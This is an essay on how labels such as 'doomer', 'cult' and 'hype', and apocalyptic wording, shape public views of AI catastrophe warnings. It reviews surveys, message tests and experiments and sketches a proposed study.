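A newspaper might call a researcher a "doomer" when she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and asks for outside testing. One reader might conclude that she is sure the world will end, find this absurd and stop reading. Another might draw the same conclusion but become more worried, alarmed that an expert could be so sure. A third might think she has given up and not understand why she wants tests. The first two reactions could cancel out in an average of readers' responses.

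Some people who worry about AI have argued on their own forums for dropping the word "doomer". Their main objection is that it turns an estimate into an identity, so someone who hears a good argument and lowers their estimate of the danger from 30% to 10% seems to be leaving a tribe. Opponents also use the word, often mockingly, and people rarely discuss anything well with those who mock them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" (someone who wants faster progress in AI) as examples of name-calling in an online debate that has begun to turn tribal.

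Others reply that there is no better short name than "doomer". "AI safety" covers many people who don't expect a catastrophe. "AI pessimist" would include Timnit Gebru, who severely criticises the AI industry but rejects the warnings of extinction. One critic of the movement wrote that he would gladly use whatever name its members agreed on, but until they did, he had to be either inaccurate or rude, and he preferred to be rude. This is a decent defence in conversation or on a platform with a character limit, but it is much weaker for a newspaper, which has room to print "people who think AI could kill everyone".

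People called "doomers" could also adopt the word with pride, as some members of the peak oil forums did. Some people in AI safety circles in Berkeley already use it among themselves without scorn. Adopting the word might make it less hurtful, but its meaning would remain vague, and doing so would probably strengthen the identity that the objectors dislike. The label may also not matter much, because social media would divide people into camps whatever the camps were called.

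### Names people like

The movement's own names are easier to study. Rethink Priorities tested several of them in the United States and Britain, asking people to rate how much they liked each on a seven-point scale. In one survey, it randomly split about 2,100 Americans into three groups. One saw only names, such as "effective altruism" or "existential security", another saw only a short description of each idea, and the third saw both.

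People rated most names lower without a description, apparently because more of them gave a neutral answer when they didn't know what a name meant. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well even without one. But people liked "longtermism", the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, less than the other ideas whether they saw the name, the description or both, so the name can't be the whole problem.

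In the British survey, about 1,200 people rated names and descriptions together.

| Name, with a description | Average liking (out of 7) | Share expected to rate "AI safety" higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

"Effective altruism" scored about the same as "effective giving" and "climate change action", so British people did not hear it as an insult when it came with a friendly description. They might well rate it lower if they first saw the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The surveys predate that slogan and the other attacks of September 2026.

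Each person in the British survey rated every name, which probably encouraged comparisons that people don't make in ordinary life. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this, describes the studies as pilots and warns against reading too much into them. Before publishing the results, it set up betting markets on six of them, and bettors picked the wrong winner in four, for example by predicting that "effective giving" would beat "AI safety". People who feel sure how the word "doomer" affects an audience are probably overconfident.

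People can like a name without believing the claims associated with it. Someone might like "AI safety" for the same reason they like "road safety" and still think that AI will never threaten anyone's life, while someone terrified of AI might find "existential security" pompous. Participants who saw only the names were told to judge them on their own, even if they hadn't heard of the terms. These surveys can help a charity choose a name for its website, but they can't show whether a better or worse name would change how likely people think a catastrophe is.

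### Keeping quiet

A word can do harm without changing anyone's opinion if people who share the worry stop mentioning it. The best evidence again comes from research on conspiracy theories. Douglas and colleagues describe two French experiments by Lantian and others. In the first, internet users had to write a text either supporting or criticising conspiracy theories about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Those who wrote in support were more afraid of being excluded. In the second, participants had to defend or attack such theories before an imaginary audience. In both experiments, participants seemed to fear exclusion because they expected others to judge them badly.

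Both sides in these experiments saw the label "conspiracy theories", so the fear may have come from defending an unpopular view rather than from the label. The experiments also measured fear, not whether people stayed silent. People who are afraid may still speak but call their views something else. Wood and Douglas found some evidence of this in comments on news reports about the attacks of 11 September 2001. People who doubted the official account rarely called their own views conspiracy theories and argued back when others did, and some preferred the term "conspiracy facts".

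The experiment by Douglas and colleagues also found no sign that the label made people expect more ridicule for those who believed a statement. People may already know which opinions are embarrassing. If so, a worried official might keep quiet about AI risk because it sounds like science fiction, even if nobody had ever used the word "doomer". To tell whether the word itself keeps people quiet, an experiment would have to vary it and then give people a real chance to speak.

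### The missing experiment

Such an experiment is feasible. Every participant would read a short news article about an AI researcher who warns of a catastrophe and asks for outside testing of new systems. The researcher would be fictional because many people already have opinions about Altman or Yudkowsky. The article would give her estimate of the probability of catastrophe, say 10%, so that the word "doomer" could not mislead readers about it. The experimenters would randomly assign each participant one of four versions of the article.

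| Group | What the article contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | The researcher's warning alone |
| 2 | The warning and a critic who says she is wrong |
| 3 | The same, but the critic also calls her a doomer |
| 4 | The same, but the critic also says she belongs to a cult |

The second group is essential because readers also learn from an insult that somebody disagrees, which might by itself lower their estimate of the danger. Comparing the third and fourth groups with the second isolates the effect of the insult, which the Kennedy experiment could not do. The critic would need the same name and job in every version, and no party affiliation, because a politician's insult would also act as a party cue.

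After reading, people would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, rate the researcher's honesty and knowledge separately, and say whether the government should require outside tests. They would also rate the critic, since insults may damage the person who uses them. Then they would be invited to sign a real petition for outside testing. Half would be told that their names would be public, and half that their names would stay private. If "doomer" reduced public signatures but not private ones, without changing estimates of the danger, that would be good evidence that it silences people.

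At the end, the researchers should ask readers what the article called the speaker and what they take "doomer" to mean. They shouldn't exclude those who misremember the label, because the label may affect who remembers it, and excluding people would then make the groups differ. A second survey two weeks later that doesn't mention the article would show whether any change in belief lasted.

The experiment would need roughly 9,700 people, or about 2,400 per group, to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. That seems a sensible target because it is a little smaller than the effect of the blunter chatbot warning. If people's estimates of the danger have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, it is a change of 2.5 points. The sample size comes from the usual power calculation, with a stricter threshold to limit false positives across six comparisons (two insults, each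 tested on belief, credibility and signing). It would be enough to detect a fall in petition signing from 60% to 55%, but comparing public and private signing would need a larger effect or more people.

A study of this size would be informative even if it found no effect, because the margin of error on each difference would be about ±0.06 standard deviations, less than half of Wood's. It could also detect a difference between Republicans and Democrats of about 0.2 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. It would measure only the effect of reading one article once. To study repetition, researchers could send people a short AI news digest every week for three months, with the insults in only some versions.

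## The charge that warnings are hype

"Hype" is closer to an argument than "cult" or "doomer", which are personal insults, but critics use it to make three different claims. Some mean that the danger is smaller than the warnings imply. Some mean that AI companies spread the warnings to sell their products or win favourable rules. Others mean that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Someone who accepts one claim has no particular reason to accept the others, because an honest scientist can exaggerate and a company can profit from a true warning.

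The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna come close to making all three in their book *The AI Con*. They grant that some signers of public statements about AI risk are sincere. They write that for others the supposed danger is "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract money. They name Musk and Altman, who have AI ventures to finance, and Malo Bourgon, who has a research centre to fund. Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion, quotes these passages in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. He adds that Bender and Hanna want people to ignore predictions of utopia and apocalypse and look at how existing AI affects jobs, information and the environment.

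### Is the danger exaggerated?

In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says he thinks journalists have been too impressed by people who build AI. He recounts that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, another researcher there, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball complains that hardly anyone asked where such estimates come from.

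That complaint is fair, because knowing how to build a language model doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction, and nobody has measured the 10%. But Ball also writes that the real counter-argument is about "the framing", not the probabilities. This leaves little support for the charge of exaggeration, because anyone who says an estimate is too high needs a reason to prefer a lower one.

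Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, hints at such a reason in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He opens by describing an AI panic that could come from that autumn's news, then reveals that it dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. Readers may conclude that these alarms recur regularly and can be ignored. However, the letter didn't predict a catastrophe by 2026, so the lack of one is weak evidence that its signatories were wrong.

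Even if the warnings are exaggerated, the danger could still be serious. A House of Lords report took roughly this position, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises it. The Lords thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they should not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But they also said nobody could rule out a catastrophe, and noted the lack of early-warning signs. If the true chance is 1%, Hubinger's figure is at least ten times too high. But few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, so the smaller number would still justify a good deal of caution.

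### Selling the product

Serazio's main argument is that the warnings help to sell AI, whether or not the speakers intend it. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, so they need investors to believe that they have the most powerful technology in history. Anyone who believes that AI could end civilisation would also expect it to handle work emails. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he thinks the warnings can be "both alarmist and advertising".

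Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, said on a call quoted in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) that the warnings were part fundraising, part self-justification, part audience engagement and "probably a little part ego, too". Paul Keary, who runs the consulting firm Teneo, told Axios that some executives see the warnings as a sign of real concern.

It isn't obvious that frightening people sells AI. Johnson mentions a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways. Amazon evidently thought that jokes about a murderous product would not put buyers off, but that doesn't show that serious warnings attract them. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include empowerment and efficiency. So when companies pay to advertise AI, they seem to promise help with ordinary life,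 which counts against the idea that doom is their best pitch, though they may pitch investors differently.

The financial evidence is thin too. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, but investors could have had many reasons to buy. Natasha Lennard, a journalist critical of the industry, notes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, but a few days of share prices can't settle the matter either way. If Serazio's claim is about effects and not intentions, a better test would be to show some possible customers or investors an executive's warning and measure what they would pay for the product or the shares, but he cites no such test.

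The claim that companies invented the warnings to sell AI is harder to defend than the claim that the warnings help sales. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had no AI product to sell, gave similar warnings for years. Ball mentions both men and writes that AI companies exploited a long history of stories about intelligent machines. That claim is easier to defend than his subtitle, which calls the danger "a story imposed by the AI industry itself".

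Resignations are further evidence against the sales motive. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. People are unlikely to quit one of the most valuable companies in the world in order to promote it. The evidence isn't perfect, because people who leave may still own shares in the company, and a dramatic exit can make an unknown researcher famous. But resignations make it much harder to argue that everyone who gives the warning is pretending.

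The resignations are weak evidence against Ball's other suggestion, that the heads of the industry have come to believe their own myth. Someone who absorbed that myth at work could sincerely resign over it. Adam Becker, whom Johnson also quotes, calls most technology experts who talk about apocalyptic AI "grifters", but thinks that even the sincere ones serve the same interests, because they make the machines sound almost magical. No resignation could refute this last claim, since it doesn't depend on what anyone believes or wants.

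### Winning the rules

Critics also accuse companies of frightening officials to get regulations that keep out competitors. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, and the executives Andreessen calls "Bootleggers" have the same motive. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. The worry is reasonable, because a million-dollar audit that a large company can easily afford may put a start-up out of business.

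One way to test the suspicion that warnings about AI are meant to promote rules that crush start-ups is to read the proposed rules and see who would bear their cost. A bill that exempts small companies or applies only to the most expensive systems would be a poor way to crush start-ups. The suspicion is much more plausible if every developer needs a licence and the largest companies help decide who gets one.

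The companies' behaviour also fits this accusation badly. Altman has asked for more oversight, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has funded a political group that opposes AI rules, which would be an odd way to seek regulation. This fits better with the idea that some people at OpenAI like the glamour of a dangerous product but don't want the restrictions, or simply that its executives disagree.

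### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Whatever the executives believe, Lennard writes, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the known harms of AI, among which she counts data centres and AI weapons. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings of September 2026 came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. The editors of *Nature* had made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial, telling people in the headline to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how public bodies and journals judge such risks, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

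Unlike the other claims, this one has been tested directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people and hypotheses registered in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic danger, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

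Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table compares people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
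| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks an effect that could plausibly be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. With that many, a few will look true by chance, so they used a stricter test that accounts for the number of hypotheses.

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing one, by 6% or 7% of the scale's length. When the June participants answered the same question on a ten-point scale, the effect was +0.31 and did not pass the stricter test. Most of the numbers in the other three rows are positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. Reading about extinction may instead have made people a little more worried about AI in general.

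The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the May experiment, which narrowly missed the stricter threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.051). In June, with more people, the estimate was +0.11, and its p-value implies an uncertainty range of about −0.2 to +0.4. A simple average of the two experiments is about −0.15, give or take 0.2, so the results are still compatible with a small distraction but make a large one unlikely, at least from a single set of headlines.

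In all groups, people rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms. The public in 2024 was not thinking only about catastrophe, though many people who call the warnings a distraction seem to assume it was.

Five headlines are a very small dose compared with years of news, though. The rating scales also let participants worry about everything at once, whereas editors have limited space and legislative committees have limited time. If the warnings do crowd out other problems, they probably do so in newsrooms and legislatures. To find out, researchers would have to compare the number of hearings, bills and research grants, and the amount of news coverage, before and after a wave of warnings. Even the direction of the effect on policy is uncertain, because people who campaign about present harms and those who campaign about catastrophe can also help each other. For example, a rule that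 requires outside testing may serve both.

Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test what happens when someone calls a warning a distraction. Given their result, the complaint is probably wrong about individual readers, but a reader who believes it may still stop listening to the warning.

A poll taken after the September warnings is consistent with the experiments. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. If the executives hoped to distract people from AI's effects on daily life, they don't seem to have succeeded. However, other news in those six months could have moved the figure in either direction.

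### How many people suspect a sales pitch

The research company Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13 to 15 September 2026. About half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% said that such statements were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), Landymore says the 26% see a "marketing stunt", which sounds more cynical, and calls the doubters "a loud minority".

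One adult in four is a fairly large minority, but the figure doesn't show that critics persuaded anyone, because people who already dislike technology companies could suspect them of lying without hearing from critics. Also, some people answered the poll before Trump's "hoax" post of 14 September and others answered after it.

The question also makes respondents choose between belief and marketing, which is too simple. Serazio would say that the leaders may well believe the warning but that it is still marketing. Respondents who agree with him had to pick one answer or neither, and about a quarter of the sample picked neither. The question was also specifically about AI leaders, and someone who thinks Altman is selling something may still take Hinton seriously.

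Both news reports compare Trump voters with Harris voters on the size of the danger and on a pause, but not on the leaders' motives. That comparison would be useful because suspicion of a sales pitch could come from either side. Lennard attacks the executives from the left, and Sacks and Andreessen attack them from the right. The published totals also do not show whether the 26% are less afraid than everyone else. About two-thirds of the whole sample saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and some of them may think both that the executives are cynical and that the danger is real.

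### Does alleging a motive lower belief?

The closest experiments concern attacks on scientists and their research. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), by Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, reports experiments with 439 American students and then 199 American adults aged 23 to 83. Participants judged claims that were invented or chosen for being unfamiliar. Each person saw six claims on their own and six with an added sentence that attacked the research or the researcher. In one claim, a Dr Martinez reports that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. The sentence about a conflict of interest said that the powder's maker had paid Dr Martinez as a consultant for more than eight years.

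People rated each claim on a six-point scale and were told to judge whether the claim was true, not what they thought of the scientist. The table shows how much each attack lowered the average rating compared with the rating for the same claims alone.

| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
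| The scientist has a conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Other researchers think the scientist is sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

In the experiments by Barnes and colleagues, a conflict of interest lowered belief about as much as a flaw in the study or even fraud, and the differences between these attacks could easily be chance. The researchers had expected the attacks on the evidence to lower it most. Both attacks on competence had little or no effect. These experiments found that a short sentence about a speaker can change what people believe, while those on the label "conspiracy theory" found almost no effect. But the sentence gave people new information, whereas "conspiracy theory" mostly expresses an attitude.

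It seems plausible to me, with some reservations, that "hype" does more damage than "doomer", because people who use it are questioning a speaker's motives rather than their judgement.

The attacks on competence were vaguer than the others. One repeated gossip that "many researchers feel that he is sloppy," while a report of fraud came from an ethics committee. Moreover, in the climate experiment, people's opinion of the scientists' skill did seem to matter.

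The attack is also probably weaker against a company chief than against Dr Martinez. Readers learned of Dr Martinez's consulting fees only from the experimenters, but everyone who has heard of Altman knows that he runs an AI company. A critic who points this out tells them nothing new, and they may already have discounted what Altman says.

Whether the claim serves the speaker's interest matters even more. Dr Martinez took money from a manufacturer and praised its powder. If he had taken the money and reported that the powder causes cancer, most people would have trusted him more, because he would have been speaking against the people who paid him. A chief executive who says that AI could kill everyone also seems, at first sight, to be speaking against their own interest. Anyone who calls the warning hype first has to convince the audience that frightening people is good for business, and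 about half of the *Politico* sample evidently didn't think so.

Each claim in the experiments came from one scientist, whereas many people warn about AI. If Dr Martinez is corrupt, the reader has no other reason to believe in the foot powder, but if Altman is corrupt, Hinton and Bostrom have still given much the same warning. Dr Martinez also reported something that had already happened, while the executives are making a forecast, so people may judge it more by their own opinions of technology than by who is speaking.

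Doubts about a warner's motive should, at most, cancel the warning's effect on belief. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, reads Amodei's call for a slowdown and moves to 10%. A critic then persuades her that Amodei would have written the same thing even if AI were harmless. She should go back to 5%, but she has no reason to go lower, since a worthless warning isn't evidence of safety. If an experiment found that the word "hype" pushed readers' estimates below those of people who had never seen the warning, sensible discounting would not explain the result.

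### Why suspicion can go with support for rules

People who think AI executives exaggerate AI's dangers for profit may still want outside checks on their companies. If a company's leaders would mislead the public to raise money, they might also hide a failed safety test, which is a reason to have someone else do the testing. A person who doesn't believe in a catastrophe at all can also want outside checks because of biased software or faked videos.

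Calling the warnings "hype" could move two audiences in opposite directions on regulation, depending on which motive the critic alleges. Someone who hears that companies use fear to sell products has a reason to want more control over those companies, while someone who hears that they use it to win favourable rules has a reason to oppose those rules. Among the critics who make the charge, Bender and Hanna want more attention to what AI companies do now, while Andreessen wants the government to keep out of the way.

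The Quinnipiac poll shows that distrust and support for rules often go together. It found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. If everyone answered both questions, at most 14% did not support the standards, so at least 60% of Americans distrusted the leaders and supported the standards. That is at least four in five of the people who distrusted the leaders. The poll also found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so by the same arithmetic, at least 47% had this concern and distrusted the leaders.

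This doesn't mean that distrust causes support. Support could also be higher among people who trust the leaders, given these totals. Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, not about why executives give warnings. But the overlap rules out the possibility that most people who distrust the industry also dismiss the danger or reject the rules.

Distrust is also common in both parties. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Republicans remained the most trusting group, but their trust fell the most, from 41% to 35%. Researchers testing the word "hype" would therefore need to specify which motive the critic alleges. If they measured only support for regulation, a fall in belief in the warnings and a rise in distrust of businesses could cancel out.

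## Apocalyptic wording in the warnings themselves

Opponents describe AI warnings with words like "cult", "doomer" and "hype", and some critics think the people who give the warnings choose their own words badly. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Musk has compared building AI to summoning a demon. Helena's *Charting a Third Way for AI* accepts that the dangers are real but criticizes many opponents of AI for treating extinction as almost inevitable and letting their concern turn into "despondent fatalism".

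If that is right, people who hear such talk may stop listening or give up. Talk of the end of the world might also remind them of religion, making the word "cult" easier to apply. Researchers have tested reactions to extinction warnings several times but apparently never asked whether the warnings sounded religious, so that part of the complaint is mostly guesswork.

### Whether people shut out talk of extinction

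In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument that apocalyptic warnings fail, though they share the worry behind them. They draw on three ideas from psychology. According to terror management theory, people avoid or reject reminders of their own death. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like "AI 2027", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, feels unrealistic. And they engage most easily with things they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with a machine takeover.

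Trippenbach and Scala, both of the Seismic Foundation, and their colleagues also found that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a poor measure of belief, though, because someone who hears a warning on the news and believes it may have no reason to look it up.

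If people shut out reminders of death when the subject is AI, a frightening article should leave them no more worried than before. A master's student at Oxford tested roughly this on 1,200 Americans, randomly assigning each to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the danger, the hopeful one described promising ways to reduce it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

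The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9% gave the risk of extinction the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. So the article led at least some people who would otherwise have dismissed the danger to take it more seriously.

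Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect. This is the nearest thing to evidence that alarming language damages a speaker's credibility. But the student wrote all three articles, and they differed in more than tone, so something else in the fearful one may have made it less credible. The student also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses and asks people to treat the results with caution.

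*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second test, which used published journalism. Ninety-seven Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. One excerpt compared AI to nuclear weapons and described a clock ticking.

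Participants came away with a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for this question, meaning the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to AI risk. The packet covered several kinds of harm, and 97 people is a small sample, so the researchers could have missed a small change in this belief.

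### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, of the university's physics department, who raised common objections. Soares also took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

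The average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, rose about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People picked one of seven ranges, and the middle ones were 20 points wide, so the median moved up by a single range.

| Prior familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
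|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed the most. If the arguments caused the change, one would expect this, because the others had heard them before. The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it means very little.

Kestin and Soares had no control group. The answers were anonymous, but people who had just spent an hour with Soares knew which answer he hoped for, and some may have given it out of politeness. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so the comparison leaves them out. If the talk annoyed anyone, they seem the most likely to have left early or ignored the second survey.

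The audience, who had chosen to hear Soares talk about his book, also differed greatly from the public. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates.

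The survey is therefore decent evidence that an hour of talk about extinction doesn't repel people who came to hear it, but it provides almost no evidence about people who wouldn't have come. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a study of American and Dutch readers, also lacks a comparison group, because every participant saw the same material and answered questions before and after.

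### Mythic words and plain ones

A speaker can predict extinction in technical or biblical language. Most of the tests compare warnings of disaster with more cheerful messages, so they can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of its wording.

In the earliest of these studies, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI in March 2020. They randomly assigned participants to also read a sentence about how AI could improve lives, a sentence about how it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", both sentences, or neither. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

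| What people read | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Only the definition | 2.50 |
| It can improve lives | 2.59 |
| It could end humanity | 2.41 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |

The 0.18-point gap in support between people who read the hopeful sentence and those who read the frightening one is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Neither group differed clearly from the people who read only the definition. Bingaman and colleagues' standard deviations imply that the frightening sentence changed support by between −0.21 and +0.03 points, so a single sentence about the end of humanity reduced support for AI modestly at most.

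Some participants also saw pictures, which had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the frightening sentence next to pictures of killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful sentence next to pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants. Bingaman and colleagues think that words and pictures reinforced each other when they matched. This is plausible, and the combined effect is statistically significant. But there were 16 combinations with about 120 people in each, and the highest and lowest of 16 small groups will look far apart partly by chance.

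Bingaman and colleagues call the frightening sentence a "Pandora's box" frame, but participants never saw that phrase. They read a plain statement about extinction, so we can learn little from the experiment about mythic language. The experiment also measured support for the technology, and someone can become more worried that AI will end humanity and still want the government to fund research on it, perhaps to make it safer.

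Hou and colleagues tested style more directly, by rewording texts about AI without changing their content. In the main part of their experiment, they edited neutral articles about chatbots and recommendation systems into two versions, one describing the software as thinking, behaving and making decisions, and the other describing patterns and mechanisms. Among the 718 people who read one of these versions, views changed by about the same amount with either wording. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control, and was inconclusive on the other. In a German experiment with 862 people, machine-like wording in a news-style article modestly raised trust in AI. However, two earlier studies that Hou and colleagues cite found that similar changes in wording had no overall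 effect on how people judged AI products.

So the content of a text seems to matter more than its vocabulary, at least after one reading. This may not hold for "demon" or "apocalypse", which are much stranger in an article about software than "think" or "decide", words most people already use about their computers. Still, the result gives campaigners reason to doubt that replacing a few dramatic words with calmer ones would make the same prediction of extinction much easier to accept.

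Frightening material may also change how readers talk. After the "Doomsday" packet, people described a chatbot in slightly more human terms than before. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but they report a Bayes factor of only 2.7 and elsewhere call a factor of 2.9 weak. It is safer to treat the result as a hint.

### Fear, hope and support for rules

Making people more worried doesn't necessarily make them want the rules that the speaker wants. The Oxford student asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support above the level in the control group. The hopeful article raised it most, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives firm evidence that each article raised support, but not that hope works better than fear.

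People who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation, whichever article they had read. The hopeful article seems to have won as much support for regulation as the fearful one because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. This explanation is plausible, since people who are terrified of AI have little reason to ask for a regulatory agency if they think none could control it.

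The fearful article was best at building support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and readers who felt hopeful supported it less. A person who has just read about promising safety work may see less need to stop. Campaigners who want a pause might therefore be right to write about the same danger differently from those who want an agency.

In the experiment, readers of the fearful article and readers of the hopeful one both said they were more likely than the control group to look for information about AI risk and to start a conversation about it in the next six months. This goes against the charge of fatalism, which predicts that readers would lose interest. However, the effects were small, and these were only stated intentions.

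Hou and colleagues found that readers had less confidence that testing can make AI safe after reading the "Doomsday" packet (the Bayes factor was about 37, strong evidence). This is more awkward for people who use frightening language, because outside testing is one of the mildest and most popular safety measures, and a warning that makes it look futile could weaken support for it. That effect on support is a guess, since the researchers asked how well testing works, not whether the government should require it. Some speakers might not mind the loss of confidence. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks methods that work on today's systems could fail on stronger ones.

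Another problem with this finding is that Hou and colleagues, to avoid repetition, asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions tended to get gloomier answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing the "Doomsday" readers with those who read the neutral packets would have dealt with this, because both groups answered the same questions, but the reported result compares only the "Doomsday" readers' answers before and after. The question about AI's overall effect on society doesn't have this problem, because it was identical both times.

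### The message test in which extinction came last

All this seems to conflict with the best-known result on the subject. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. They came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

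"Worst" here means least compelling relative to the other messages. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message's score depends on how often people picked it as best and how often as worst, so a message picked equally often as each scores zero. Someone who found all 18 messages alarming would still have had to pick a least compelling one in every question. A low score therefore shows that people found other messages more compelling, but it doesn't show that the message failed to worry them, let alone that it made them worry less.

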